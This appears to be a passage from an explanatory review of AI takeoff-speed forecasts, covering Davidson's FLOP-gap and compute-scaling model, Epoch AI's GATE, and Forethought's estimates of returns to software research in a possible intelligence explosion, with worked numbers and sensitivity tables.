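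GPT-1 and AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II, are about the same size, but training GPT-1 took 10^19 FLOP and training AlphaStar took 2 × 10^23, about 4 OOMs more. The reviewer pointed out that such differences can add up, so if language tasks span 4 OOMs and some jobs need AlphaStar's kind of training, the whole gap could exceed 8 OOMs.

For progress within one domain, Davidson relied on his impression of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are about 2.5 OOMs apart in effective compute. He guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them. Go suggests a much smaller gap, since going from an intermediate amateur to the best player in the world takes between 4 and 9 doublings of training compute, or roughly 1 to 3 OOMs.

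The reviewer would discard most of the evidence from single domains. AI has already passed the best people in some fields while barely starting in others, so the range of skill within one field is weak evidence of the gap between the easiest and hardest jobs. This seems a strong objection to using Go as evidence, but a weaker one to using language models, since so much work involves language.

Human brains also suggest a narrow gap. Davidson estimates that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A brain ten times larger takes 24 such increases, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If training data grow along with the size of an AI model, a model ten times larger needs 100 times the training compute, so the gap is 2 OOMs. But people with larger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from. If the data stay the same, the gap is 1 OOM, and narrowing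 the IQ range to 70–125 cuts it to about half an OOM.

Comparisons with animals are just as flexible. Comparisons with chimpanzees suggest a gap of 1 to 2 OOMs, and comparisons with rats suggest 4 to 6. The rat estimate assumes that rats could do a fifth of human cognitive work if evolution had selected them for it.

The gap could be wide if AGI needs training on long tasks. A month is more than 5 OOMs longer than ten seconds, so if ten-second tasks are enough to train AI for 20% of work but AGI needs month-long ones, the gap is more than 5 OOMs even if the models are the same size.

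The gap could be narrow because partial automation is difficult. If each job requires 90 of 100 small tasks, and employers can't automate part of a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks, then AI has little effect until it can do most of the small tasks, and soon afterwards it can do every job. The reviewer objected to representing this with a smaller gap. A delay in adopting AI and a short distance between capability levels may both shorten the measured takeoff, but events during the takeoff could look very different in the two cases.

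With values of 2.5 OOMs for human brains and 5 for task length, the five numerical estimates average 4.2 OOMs under Davidson's weights, close to his best guess of 4. The average rises to 5 without the two brain comparisons.

More evidence of the same kinds probably wouldn't narrow the range much, because the methods measure different things. Comparing brains shows how far general ability must rise when all abilities rise together, while comparing domains shows how uneven AI's abilities are. Someone who expects general ability to matter most will choose a gap near 1 OOM, and someone who expects AI to remain uneven will choose one near 8 OOM. Nobody could measure the gap to settle this in 2023, because AI was still far from the 20% level where the gap begins.

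### Why a narrower gap brings AGI later

If the AGI training requirement is held fixed, a narrower gap makes takeoff faster but delays AGI. The reviewer found this so counterintuitive that they recommended reminding readers wherever it came up.

This rough calculation assumes that AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, that effective compute starts at the level of the largest training run of 2022, and that it grows by 0.5 OOMs a year when people do all the research. As AI takes over tasks, the time needed for each OOM falls in proportion to the share of tasks that people still do. The model's task curve then gives the following results.

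| FLOP gap (OOMs) | Years until AI can do 20% of tasks | Years from 20% to 100% | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.8 | 1.7 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 14.6 | 3.4 | 18.0 |
| 6 | 10.4 | 5.1 | 15.5 |

Without any help from AI, reaching AGI would take 23 years. Each extra order of magnitude (OOM) of gap adds about ten months to takeoff, but it brings AGI 15 months closer because AI starts helping sooner. When the largest training run reaches 10^33 effective FLOP, AI can do none of the tasks if the gap is 2 OOMs, more than a third if it is 4, and 56% if it is 6.

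The full model strengthens this effect because investors "wake up" when AI can do 6% of tasks, and a wider gap makes this happen earlier. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an article on the website Astral Codex Ten, explains that exciting demonstrations of AI cause the wake-up by persuading investors to pay for larger training runs.

Davidson's comparison with Cotra's biological anchors framework shows the same pattern. Raising the compute requirement from about 10^33 to 10^39 FLOP delays Cotra's date by 19 years, from 2043 to 2062. In Davidson's model, where the gap also widens from 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, the delay is only 12 years, from 2038 to 2050.

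When the requirement also varies, the relation between takeoff speed and AGI date can reverse. A low requirement tends to produce both an early AGI and a fast takeoff, so the two often occur together in the Monte Carlo runs.

Critics also questioned whether the reversal holds outside the model, since whatever widens the gap may change other inputs too. For example, if companies struggle to fit AI into their work after it automates the easiest 20% of tasks, the gap will be wide. But the remaining tasks may also hold research back more, and companies may have little use for AI that is expensive to run. With a gap of 7 OOMs, ρ at −1.25 and no tradeoff between training and running compute, the model gives a slower takeoff and later AGI than it does with Davidson's best guesses, even with the same training requirement. The reversal therefore applies when only the gap changes, and expecting a slow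 takeoff is not in itself a reason to expect early AGI.

### Assumptions outside the ranking

The shape of the task curve isn't one of the seven parameters, but it can matter as much as some of them. Suppose someone raises their estimate of the compute needed for AGI from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP, but still thinks AI for 20% of tasks needs 10^32. The gap grows from 4 to 7 OOMs, and the code stretches the whole curve to match. The compute needed for 6% of tasks falls about tenfold, even though they have learned nothing new about the easy tasks, and investors wake up about two and a half years earlier.

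An alternative version of the code ties the easiest tasks to the 20% level instead. In that version, the change does not move the wake-up date, and takeoff lasts 11 years rather than 8.6. Davidson defended the original curve by arguing that if tasks lie close together above the 20% level, they probably do below it too. That is reasonable as a general tendency, but he also expected the distance from about 1% to 20% to be at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, and his curve makes it less than half as large. Changing the alternative curve to match his expectation makes AGI arrive a little over two years earlier.

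Davidson argues that takeoff is unlikely to last decades unless AGI is very hard to train. He reasons that if early AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, investment and automation will enlarge training runs quickly enough to meet a moderate compute requirement in not much more than ten years. This assumes that compute limits progress. If the hardest tasks lacked good training data instead, investors might lose interest, and takeoff could be slow even with a modest compute requirement. Davidson accepts that leaving out data is a limitation and suggests that a fuller model might define a combined gap, which developers could cross with either more compute or better data.

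Automation may also create new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Davidson accounted for these tasks by including them in the AGI training requirement and lowering ρ, which makes the unautomated tasks a tighter bottleneck. But the number of new tasks depends on how long takeoff lasts, so the user would have to guess the course of takeoff before choosing the inputs for a model meant to calculate it.

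### How far to trust the order

Epoch called the parameter analysis superficial, and one reason for caution is that a parameter's effect can depend on the values of the other inputs. Lowering the parallelisation penalty exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by five years when the other inputs are at their best guesses, but by only two years when they are at their aggressive values. These figures are changes in the date of full automation, but effects on takeoff duration could vary in the same way. If so, a parameter's rank depends on the values chosen for the other inputs.

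The reviewer proposed averaging each parameter's effect over many values of the others, and doing the same for pairs of parameters to find interactions. The reviewer also suggested calculating how strongly each input correlates with takeoff speed across the Monte Carlo runs. This needs no new simulations, but if inputs are correlated with each other, one input's correlation with takeoff speed could partly reflect the effects of others.

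A parameter's importance also depends on the range it is given. If better evidence showed that AGI needs 10^32 FLOP, the task curve would limit the gap to about 5 OOMs, given what AI could do in 2022. Cutting the gap's range from 1–8 to 1–5 OOMs reduces its variance on a log scale by about 40%, so learning more about the requirement would make the gap less important too.

The requirement and the gap probably belong together at the top of the ranking. The gap's range is eightfold, and takeoff time rises roughly in proportion to it or faster, while the change in ρ in the rough calculation above less than doubles the duration. The order of the other five is much less certain. The ranking also applies only to takeoff speed. Including the trade between training and running compute brings full automation forward by about five years, even though it ranks last.

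## 2023 to 2025: starting compute, room to scale and hardware delays

If the largest training run still uses only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, a developer can enlarge it without waiting for new chips. The length of takeoff therefore depends on how much the run can grow this way, and on how fast factories and researchers can add computing power afterwards.

### How much room there is

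For the *Takeoff speeds report*, Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, estimated how much computation the world's chips could do in a year of running nonstop. He got about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for discrete graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most suited to AI, and about 2 × 10^29 FLOP with the slower processors in phones and other devices included. Davidson thinks these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. He takes 10% of the total as a realistic maximum for one training run, which could mean using 30% of the world's compute for four months. The largest run of 2022 was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than this maximum, so there was room to scale by 3 to 4 OOMs.

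The room to scale up training runs shrinks when they grow faster than the supply of chips. Davidson expected spending on the largest run to grow about 400-fold by 2030 and spending on the world's GPUs to grow about fivefold. That 80-fold gap would use up nearly 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of room and leave 1 to 2. If AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks with less than about 2 × 10^29 effective FLOP, takeoff begins before 2030 and there may be up to 3 OOMs left. Davidson's best guess for this requirement is 10^32 effective FLOP, so most of his simulated takeoffs begin later and with less room.

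He also had to guess how quickly a developer could increase its share. Between 2012 and 2018 the share of AI chips used in the largest run grew about tenfold every 18 months. Davidson expects slower growth in future, because engineers will have to spread each run over far more chips and manufacturers will have to switch from other products to AI chips. He guesses tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year, but can imagine a hundredfold increase in one year or a tenfold increase in four. (The 75% continuous growth rate that he uses in his totals is only a doubling each year. Tripling would take 110%.)

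### A gap of 2 OOMs and a gap of 4

The effect of this room is easiest to see without AI automation. Suppose a developer can gain 1 OOM by using a larger share of existing chips, and that more chips, better chips and better software together add 0.4 OOMs a year. If the FLOP gap is 4 OOMs, the other three take 3/0.4 = 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to 8. If the gap is 2 OOMs, the remaining one takes 2.5 years. Halving the gap cuts the time by two thirds because existing chips cover half of the short gap but only a quarter of the long one.

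The rate at which the share grows doesn't appear in this calculation. A developer that reaches the cap before crossing the gap gains the same 1 OOM whether it reaches the cap early or late. The rate matters only if the developer crosses the gap first. If the growing share adds s OOMs a year, the time is the larger of

(gap − room)/0.4 and gap/(0.4 + s).

Doubling the share each year instead of tripling it therefore makes no difference to the 4-OOM case but adds about four months to the 2-OOM case. The table gives the formula's results for other combinations.

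| FLOP gap (OOMs) | Room to scale (OOMs) | Years if the share can grow threefold a year | Years if it can grow a hundredfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

Only two entries are below one year. In both, the room to scale is as large as the gap, and the developer uses it very quickly. Crossing even 1 OOM takes 2.5 years if the developer already uses all the chips it can get, and crossing 4 OOMs takes at least a year even with plenty of room.

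Davidson describes what such a takeoff might look like. One large developer makes a deal with TSMC, which manufactures advanced chips, or with Nvidia, which designs them, to buy most of a year's output. It then does a training run 100 times larger than any before, and in a single step passes through most of the levels at which AI learns new tasks.

His simulations suggest that AI automation isn't necessary for this. In his medium scenario, going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks without AI automation takes 14 years on best-guess inputs, or 12 according to his summary. With every input at its aggressive value, it takes 0.9 years without automation and 0.4 years with it. Most of the reduction from 14 years to 0.4 therefore happens without AI automation. Room to scale can't explain the whole reduction, because the aggressive values include a smaller gap and better returns to research as well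 as faster scaling.

Room to scale also affects how abruptly the economy changes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. This happens in 74% of Davidson's main runs, but in only 49% of the runs with a median AGI training requirement of 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. In the runs with the lower requirement, developers tend to have more room left to scale and a smaller gap to cross.

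A small stock of chips can slow takeoff, though, because AI needs chips to run as well as to train. In Davidson's scenario for early AGI, takeoff without AI automation takes 16.5 years across the whole economy but only 8.8 years for research tasks. This is probably because AI learns the tasks before there are enough chips to replace everyone who does them. Far fewer people work in research, so the same chips are enough there.

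One way to prevent a very fast takeoff would be to use up the room to scale early, while AI is still weak. But Davidson points out that larger training runs might alert investors to AI's potential and bring AGI forward by many years, leaving less time to prepare for takeoff.

### Making more chips

Once the developer reaches its cap, chip production limits training runs. Davidson based his forecast of chip production on several rough comparisons. TSMC's revenue grew 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and 29% a year from 2019 to 2021. Munitions production in the Second World War mostly grew by 20% to 45% a year, but often by converting existing factories, which isn't possible for advanced chips. A new chip factory takes two to five years to build, and if the number of factories could double in that time, production would grow by 14% to 35% a year. He settled on 22%, a doubling about every three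 years, and would be surprised by anything below 10% or above 40%.

On Davidson's ranges, the chips available at the start matter more than how fast factories add to them. If better chips and better software continue to add 25% and 31% a year, crossing 3 OOMs takes about 10 years when chip production grows at 10% a year and about 7 years when it grows at 40%. By contrast, increasing the room to scale from 0 to 2 OOMs halves the time needed to cross a 4-OOM gap, from 10 years to 5. New factories hardly matter in a takeoff of less than two years, because it would be over before a factory begun at its start could open.

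AI automation speeds up chip production later than it speeds up research. In a simplified version of the model, once AI has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks, it contributes more to the growth of hardware and software research than rising human investment does. For chip production the figure is about 45%, partly because chip production relies more on machines and buildings. Davidson considers this part of the model conservative because chip production speeds up only as much as the whole economy does, although companies would probably direct AI towards making chips first.

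### From a better design to a working chip

A better algorithm can run on every existing chip at once, but a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. Suppose the world's computing power grows at a continuous rate of 47% a year, with the number of chips growing at 22% and their quality at 25%. After one year it reaches 1.6 times its starting level. If new chips become twice as good at the start of the year, the year's production adds twice as much computing power and the total reaches 2.2 times the starting level. If software becomes twice as efficient instead, existing chips benefit too, and effective computing power reaches 3.2 times the starting level. The Full Takeoff Model tracks the whole stock of chips for this reason, and Davidson reports that doing so makes takeoff slightly slower.

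The model also has an optional lag between designing a chip and starting to manufacture it, since a new design may require new equipment or a new factory. A constant lag lengthens takeoff only when progress speeds up, because under steady progress it delays the start and end of takeoff equally. In the median results, FLOP per dollar doubles every 0.3 years when full automation is a year away. At that pace, a one-year lag puts the chips being manufactured more than three doublings, or about 1 OOM, behind the best design. The lag is not among the seven parameters in Davidson's ranking.

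Without manufacturing delays, AI that designs chips could set off runaway growth. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative hardware research doubles FLOP per dollar 5.2 times, and that cognitive work accounts for 70% of that research. Once AI does all the cognitive work, hardware progress speeds itself up if the product of these two numbers is above 1, and it is 3.6. The 5.2 figure will probably have fallen by then, since he estimates about 7 doublings for 1970 to 2008 and about 4 for the following decade. Even so, it would have to fall a long way before manufacturing time stopped being the main limit.

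### Why hardware research responds slowly

In Davidson's model, progress depends on all the research spending that has accumulated so far, so a sudden increase in annual spending takes years to have its full effect. After the wake-up, annual spending on hardware research grows at 17% a year instead of about 5%. If it has grown at 5% for a long time before that, the accumulated total is 20 times the current year's spending. After t years of faster growth, the total grows at a rate of

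e^(0.17t) / (20 + (e^(0.17t) − 1)/0.17).

The total grows by 5% a year at first, 7.7% after four years and 10.5% after eight. With five doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of the total, hardware improves by 25% a year at first, 38% after four years and 53% after eight. The rate of improvement would eventually reach 85% a year.

Over eight years, FLOP per dollar rises by 1.3 OOMs with the extra spending, compared with 0.9 OOMs without it. It would have risen by 3 OOMs if progress had reached 85% immediately. Over three years, the extra spending adds only 0.06 OOMs. In a short takeoff, more money for hardware research comes too late to help much, unless AI increases the research effort by far more than investors do.

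The parallelisation penalty lengthens the delay. After eight years, hardware improves at 44% a year instead of 53% if the exponent is 0.7 and returns are adjusted to give the same historical progress.

Davidson worries that his model makes the response too slow. Annual spending might more than double almost at once and then keep growing at 17%. A doubling would immediately raise the accumulated total's growth from 5% to 10%, and FLOP per dollar would rise by 2.2 OOMs over eight years instead of 1.3. But he doubts that hardware research could use so much money well so quickly, because new researchers need training. US defence research grew by only about 15% a year from 1950 to 1962. Space research grew by 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, but from a small base.

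These delays matter less if software can improve quickly without more chips. Better software provides only about a fifth of the growth in effective compute while the developer's share of chips is rising, and about two fifths once that share reaches the cap. Software would contribute more in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that there is a good chance that a shortage of compute for experiments would slow such an explosion only in its late stages.

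### GATE: calculating investment instead of assuming it

Davidson chose the rates at which investment grows. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) calculates investment from its expected benefits. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, computing capacity, hardware and software research, and other capital so as to maximize the present value of all future consumption. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and leaves the planner more to invest.

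GATE includes adjustment costs for both computing capacity and other capital, which make rapid expansion more expensive than gradual expansion. Suppose that expanding capacity by a fraction x in one year costs x + x² times the value of the capacity at the start of that year. Doubling capacity in one year then costs 2 times its original value, while doubling it over four years in equal percentage steps costs about 1.2 times. The planner would pay the extra only if the additional output from having the chips sooner was worth more. GATE also allows for energy shortages, limits on hardware efficiency, and the heat that very large-scale computing would produce.

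A sensitivity analysis measures something different when a planner chooses investment than when the modeler sets its growth rates. If Davidson lowers the compute needed for full automation, the wake-up may come sooner, but investment still grows at the rates he chose. In GATE, the same change makes AI a better investment, so the planner can respond by building chips faster. The measured effect then includes that response, so the same input could rank differently in the two models even if it is varied over the same range.

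GATE's planner normally knows the future, which should also affect how much compute is available at the start of takeoff. Gradual expansion is cheaper, so a planner who knows that AI will become very valuable has reason to start building early. Real chipmakers have to worry that demand will disappear and leave their factories idle. An optional part of GATE adds some of this uncertainty. Investors don't know how much compute it takes to automate tasks, and they revise their beliefs as they see results. Epoch AI expects this to reduce investment and slow automation compared with perfect foresight. It could also produce something like Davidson's wake-up, if impressive results suddenly made investors more optimistic.

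A second option covers research that benefits people other than those who pay for it. The planner then ignores part of the benefit and spends too little on research. Users can also choose whether the people whose tasks AI takes over all move to the remaining tasks, as in Davidson's model, or all stop working.

Epoch AI published GATE with an interactive website where users can change inputs such as adjustment costs, returns to research and the compute needed for full automation. The paper's appendices give plausible ranges for these inputs and reasons for the preset values. Epoch AI used a single planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. This choice also leaves out some factors that affect the room to scale in practice, such as whether one developer can outbid the others for most of a year's chips.

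## 2025: returns to software research and the distance to its limits

Davidson's 2023 model followed AI from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. By 2025 he and others were studying a later period, which begins when AI can do all the work of AI research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether a software intelligence explosion would follow. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated how fast and how far AI would improve during one.

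A developer can use the chips that trained an AI to run copies of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading system could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected many millions within a few years. They guessed that with so much research labour, software efficiency might double every month or two instead of every six months.

Progress after that depends on the returns to software research, r. In the Full Takeoff Model, r ranked only fourth because people and new chips supplied much of the progress. Once AI does all the research and hardware is fixed, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

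Davidson and Houlden report how much progress follows within four months or a year of full automation of AI research. Neither their paper nor the other one gives a takeoff duration between two stated levels of capability.

### The growth law and its threshold

Both papers rest on a growth law that economists use for many technologies. Leaving out a constant, it is

growth rate of software = E^λ / A^β,

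where A is the level of software and E is the research input. The exponent λ is the parallelisation penalty, which is stronger the further λ falls below 1. The exponent β expresses how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does it on a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and add that r must eventually drop below 1 because computation has physical limits.

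The same r applies before AI does any of the research. If software and research input both grow steadily, E^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical data.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers each doubling requires. If that pattern continued, the AIs would complete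 infinitely many doublings within eight months of the start.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The table applies this to 20 doublings, which improve software about a millionfold (6 OOMs). The totals are multiples of the first doubling's time.

| r | 20 doublings with no parallelisation penalty (λ = 1) | 20 doublings with a strong penalty (λ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
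| 0.8 | 164 | 34 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 8.3 | 15 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 8.9 |

If the first doubling takes a month and there is no penalty, the millionfold improvement takes almost 14 years when r is 0.8 and about three and a half months when r is 2. Most of that difference comes from changes in r near the threshold. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 makes the process 20 times as fast, while raising it from 1.2 to 2 makes it only about two and a half times as fast.

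The penalty doesn't change the threshold, but it makes r matter much less. With λ at 0.3, the slowest and fastest cases differ by a factor of 4 instead of 48.

The forecast depends on λ as well as r. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the research input more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas a penalty for parallel research would make the pace less than double. With the same r and a λ of 0.3, the tenfold acceleration would take six years and require about 40 doublings, or 12 orders of magnitude of improvement. Software may not have that much room left to improve.

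An r below 1 doesn't rule out a fast year either. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They think this might be similar to the recent yearly gain from better software and more computing power combined.

### What history suggests about r

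Eth and Davidson most trust the estimate of r from Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition. Each time cumulative research input doubled, the efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled about 1.4 times. The 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.8 and 2.4, so even this estimate leaves a real chance that r is below 1.

Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for AI that learns by trial and error. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by 7% annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, and get 4. They warn against relying on this figure because jobs and degrees are a crude measure of research on algorithms.

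Eth and Davidson then adjust for what efficiency measurements miss. Techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and giving the AI access to tools, might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might raise it by another factor of two. This gives a best guess for r of about 1 to 4. But researchers made the historical gains while computing power was growing fast, which let them run more experiments and try algorithms that only work at larger scales. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their guess to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware is fixed.

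They also think the months needed to train each new system would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, because a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs.

Newer estimates do not clearly place r above or below the threshold of 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, fitted the growth law to three fields of AI. Their central estimates are all above 1, including 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision, but only the 90% interval for language models lies entirely above 1. They have little faith in the data. For example, counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. They also point out that economists developed the growth law for economies in which research grows by a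 few per cent a year, while in an intelligence explosion it would grow by orders of magnitude. If experiments need computing power that isn't growing, all their estimates fall below 1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, measures the efficiency of running AI rather than training it, because running efficiency determines how many AI researchers can run on the available chips. He divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research staff growth of 0.86 a year (both continuous rates) and gets an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

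Tadepalli's variance-based analysis covers whether an explosion happens at all, which in his model also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the variance in this outcome, and uncertainty about staff growth for 11%. The two have equal and opposite effects on r because one is divided by the other. Efficiency growth ranks higher only because its range is nearly fivefold, while the range for staff growth is less than twofold.

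### Davidson and Houlden's inputs

Davidson and Houlden define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, all thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. They assume that the supply of chips stays constant from then on. Their Monte Carlo analysis draws four inputs independently.

| Input | Low | Median | High | Distribution |
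|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times | Log-uniform |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Log-uniform |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs | Uniform |
| Exponent on research labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Log-uniform |

They call the first three the key parameters. The exponent corresponds to λ in the growth law. Its median of 0.3 combines a parallelisation exponent of 0.6 with an assumption that labour accounts for only half of software progress and compute for experiments accounts for the rest.

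The **initial speed-up** is smaller than 900 because of these diminishing returns. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Having researchers think 30 times as fast avoids the parallelisation penalty and gives a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. The combined speed-up is 15. Davidson and Houlden compare this with surveys of five AI researchers. Asked directly about the effect on overall progress, the researchers gave answers from 2 to 20 times, and the average corresponds to about 10 times for software alone. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the figure was 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

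For **r**, they start with Epoch's figure for image recognition and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image recognition systems | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI (times 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run (times 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger scales of hardware to find new algorithms for (times 9/16) | 1.7 |
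| Returns fall as software improves between now and 2030 (minus 0.5) | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting value only because large increases and decreases nearly cancel. A different choice at a single step could put r below the threshold or well above it. Davidson and Houlden had one set of evidence suggesting a factor of 1.7 for the effect of greater capability and another suggesting 2.5. If the later adjustments stay the same in percentage terms, the first factor gives a final r of about 1.0 and the second about 1.5.

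The range for returns to software research runs from a third of the median to three times the median. On a log scale, 58% of that range lies above 1, so the model's roughly 60% chance that progress initially accelerates follows from the choice of range.

The **distance to the limits** is how much more efficient training could become before further improvement is impossible. Davidson and Houlden first estimate it by comparing AI with people. A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 FLOP while growing up, and they assume that the first AI to automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be a gain of 4 orders of magnitude, and they allow for 2 to 6.

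Davidson and Houlden then list ways to learn more efficiently than people do. The largest gain comes from using a smaller network and more data, since a brain receives little data for its size. If the scaling laws for language models applied to brains, such a network could match a brain's performance with far less computation, which they estimate as a gain of 10 to 100,000 times. Better data might add a factor of 3 to 300, freedom from the brain's physical constraints a factor of 3 to 100, and "fundamental improvements" in the learning algorithm a factor of 3 to 30. All the items together total 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but they cut the top to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for catching up with people gives 6 to 16.

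The effective compute used to train AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat each tenfold increase (one OOM) as a year of AI progress. Half of that progress came from software, so a year of progress from software alone requires as much software improvement as recently took two years.

Finally, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software during a run and reaches zero at the limit. Progress therefore accelerates only for the first 1 − 1/r of the distance, where r is the starting value. If the limit is 11 OOMs away, progress accelerates for about 2 OOMs when r starts at 1.2 and about 8 OOMs when it starts at 3.6.

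### How much progress fits into a year

In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in 18% at least ten years do. The same amounts of progress happen within four months in 41% and 12% of the runs. Davidson and Houlden recommend trusting at most one significant figure, so they report the one-year results as about 60% and 20%.

Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, or between that version and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In the forecast, that much progress would start from AI that already matches human experts in AI research. The authors place their forecast between those of people who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen and those of people who expect an extremely rapid and sustained one.

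Davidson and Houlden also ran two variants, and say that their main conclusion holds in both. In the first, developers have to spend part of each software gain on shortening training runs, and the results barely change. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year then rises only from 56% to 59%, which fits their claim, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year nearly doubles, from 17% to 32%.

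They suspect the increase comes from the changed inputs. The gradual variant starts earlier, when software has more room to improve, so they raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moved the limits 3 orders of magnitude further away. Davidson later said that with the same inputs, a gradual start would make takeoff slower.

### Which inputs set the speed and which set the size

Davidson and Houlden plot a few runs that differ in one input. Doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast, without changing how far software can improve. More distant limits let progress accelerate for longer and level off at a higher point.

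Their equations are simple enough to extend this analysis to every input, varying one at a time. The next table gives the years of AI progress made in the first year after full automation as each input varies and the others stay at their medians. With every input at its median, the figure is 4.4 years.

| Input and range | Years of progress at the low value | Years of progress at the high value |
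|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research (0.4 to 3.6) | 1.0 | 11 |
| Initial speed-up (2 to 32 times) | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Distance to the limits (6 to 16 OOMs) | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Exponent on research labour (0.15 to 0.6) | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The median run is hardly an explosion, because almost all of its speed-up comes from the jump in research labour at the start. That jump makes software improve eight times as fast. Since software accounts for half of progress, this alone would give four years of progress in one year. The pace then rises by only about a third, peaks after five months and declines.

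Returns to software research (r) have the largest effect, and much of it comes from a small part of the range. Raising r from 1.0 to 1.5, which is the difference made by that single choice about capability, increases progress in the first year from about 3 years' worth to about 7. Varying the distance to the limits across its whole range changes first-year progress by less than 2 years' worth.

But the limits look unimportant here only because r is at its median, where progress starts slowing long before software gets near them. When r is 3.6, software comes close to its limit within the year, so the first year brings about 6, 11 or 16 years of progress, depending on where the limit is. When r is 0.4, it brings about 1 year of progress wherever the limit is. Similarly, the effect of the exponent on research labour depends on r. The exponent controls how sharply progress speeds up or slows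 down, so it matters little when r is close to 1.

The initial speed-up sets the starting pace, r determines whether that pace lasts, and the limits determine the total amount of progress if it does. The two headline results therefore depend on different inputs. Three years of progress covers only a fraction of the distance to the limits, so it depends mostly on r and the initial speed-up. Ten years of progress requires r to be above 1 and the limits to be more than 10 OOMs away. Under the chosen ranges, these conditions have probabilities of 58% and 60%, and both hold in 35% of draws.

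The simulated chance of ten years of progress in one year is only 18%, mostly because r falls as software approaches its limit. A reader who changed the online version of the model to keep r constant until software reached the limit got 33%. When the same reader removed the limit altogether, the chance rose to about 60%, close to the chance that r is above 1.

### Whether the limits could be much further away

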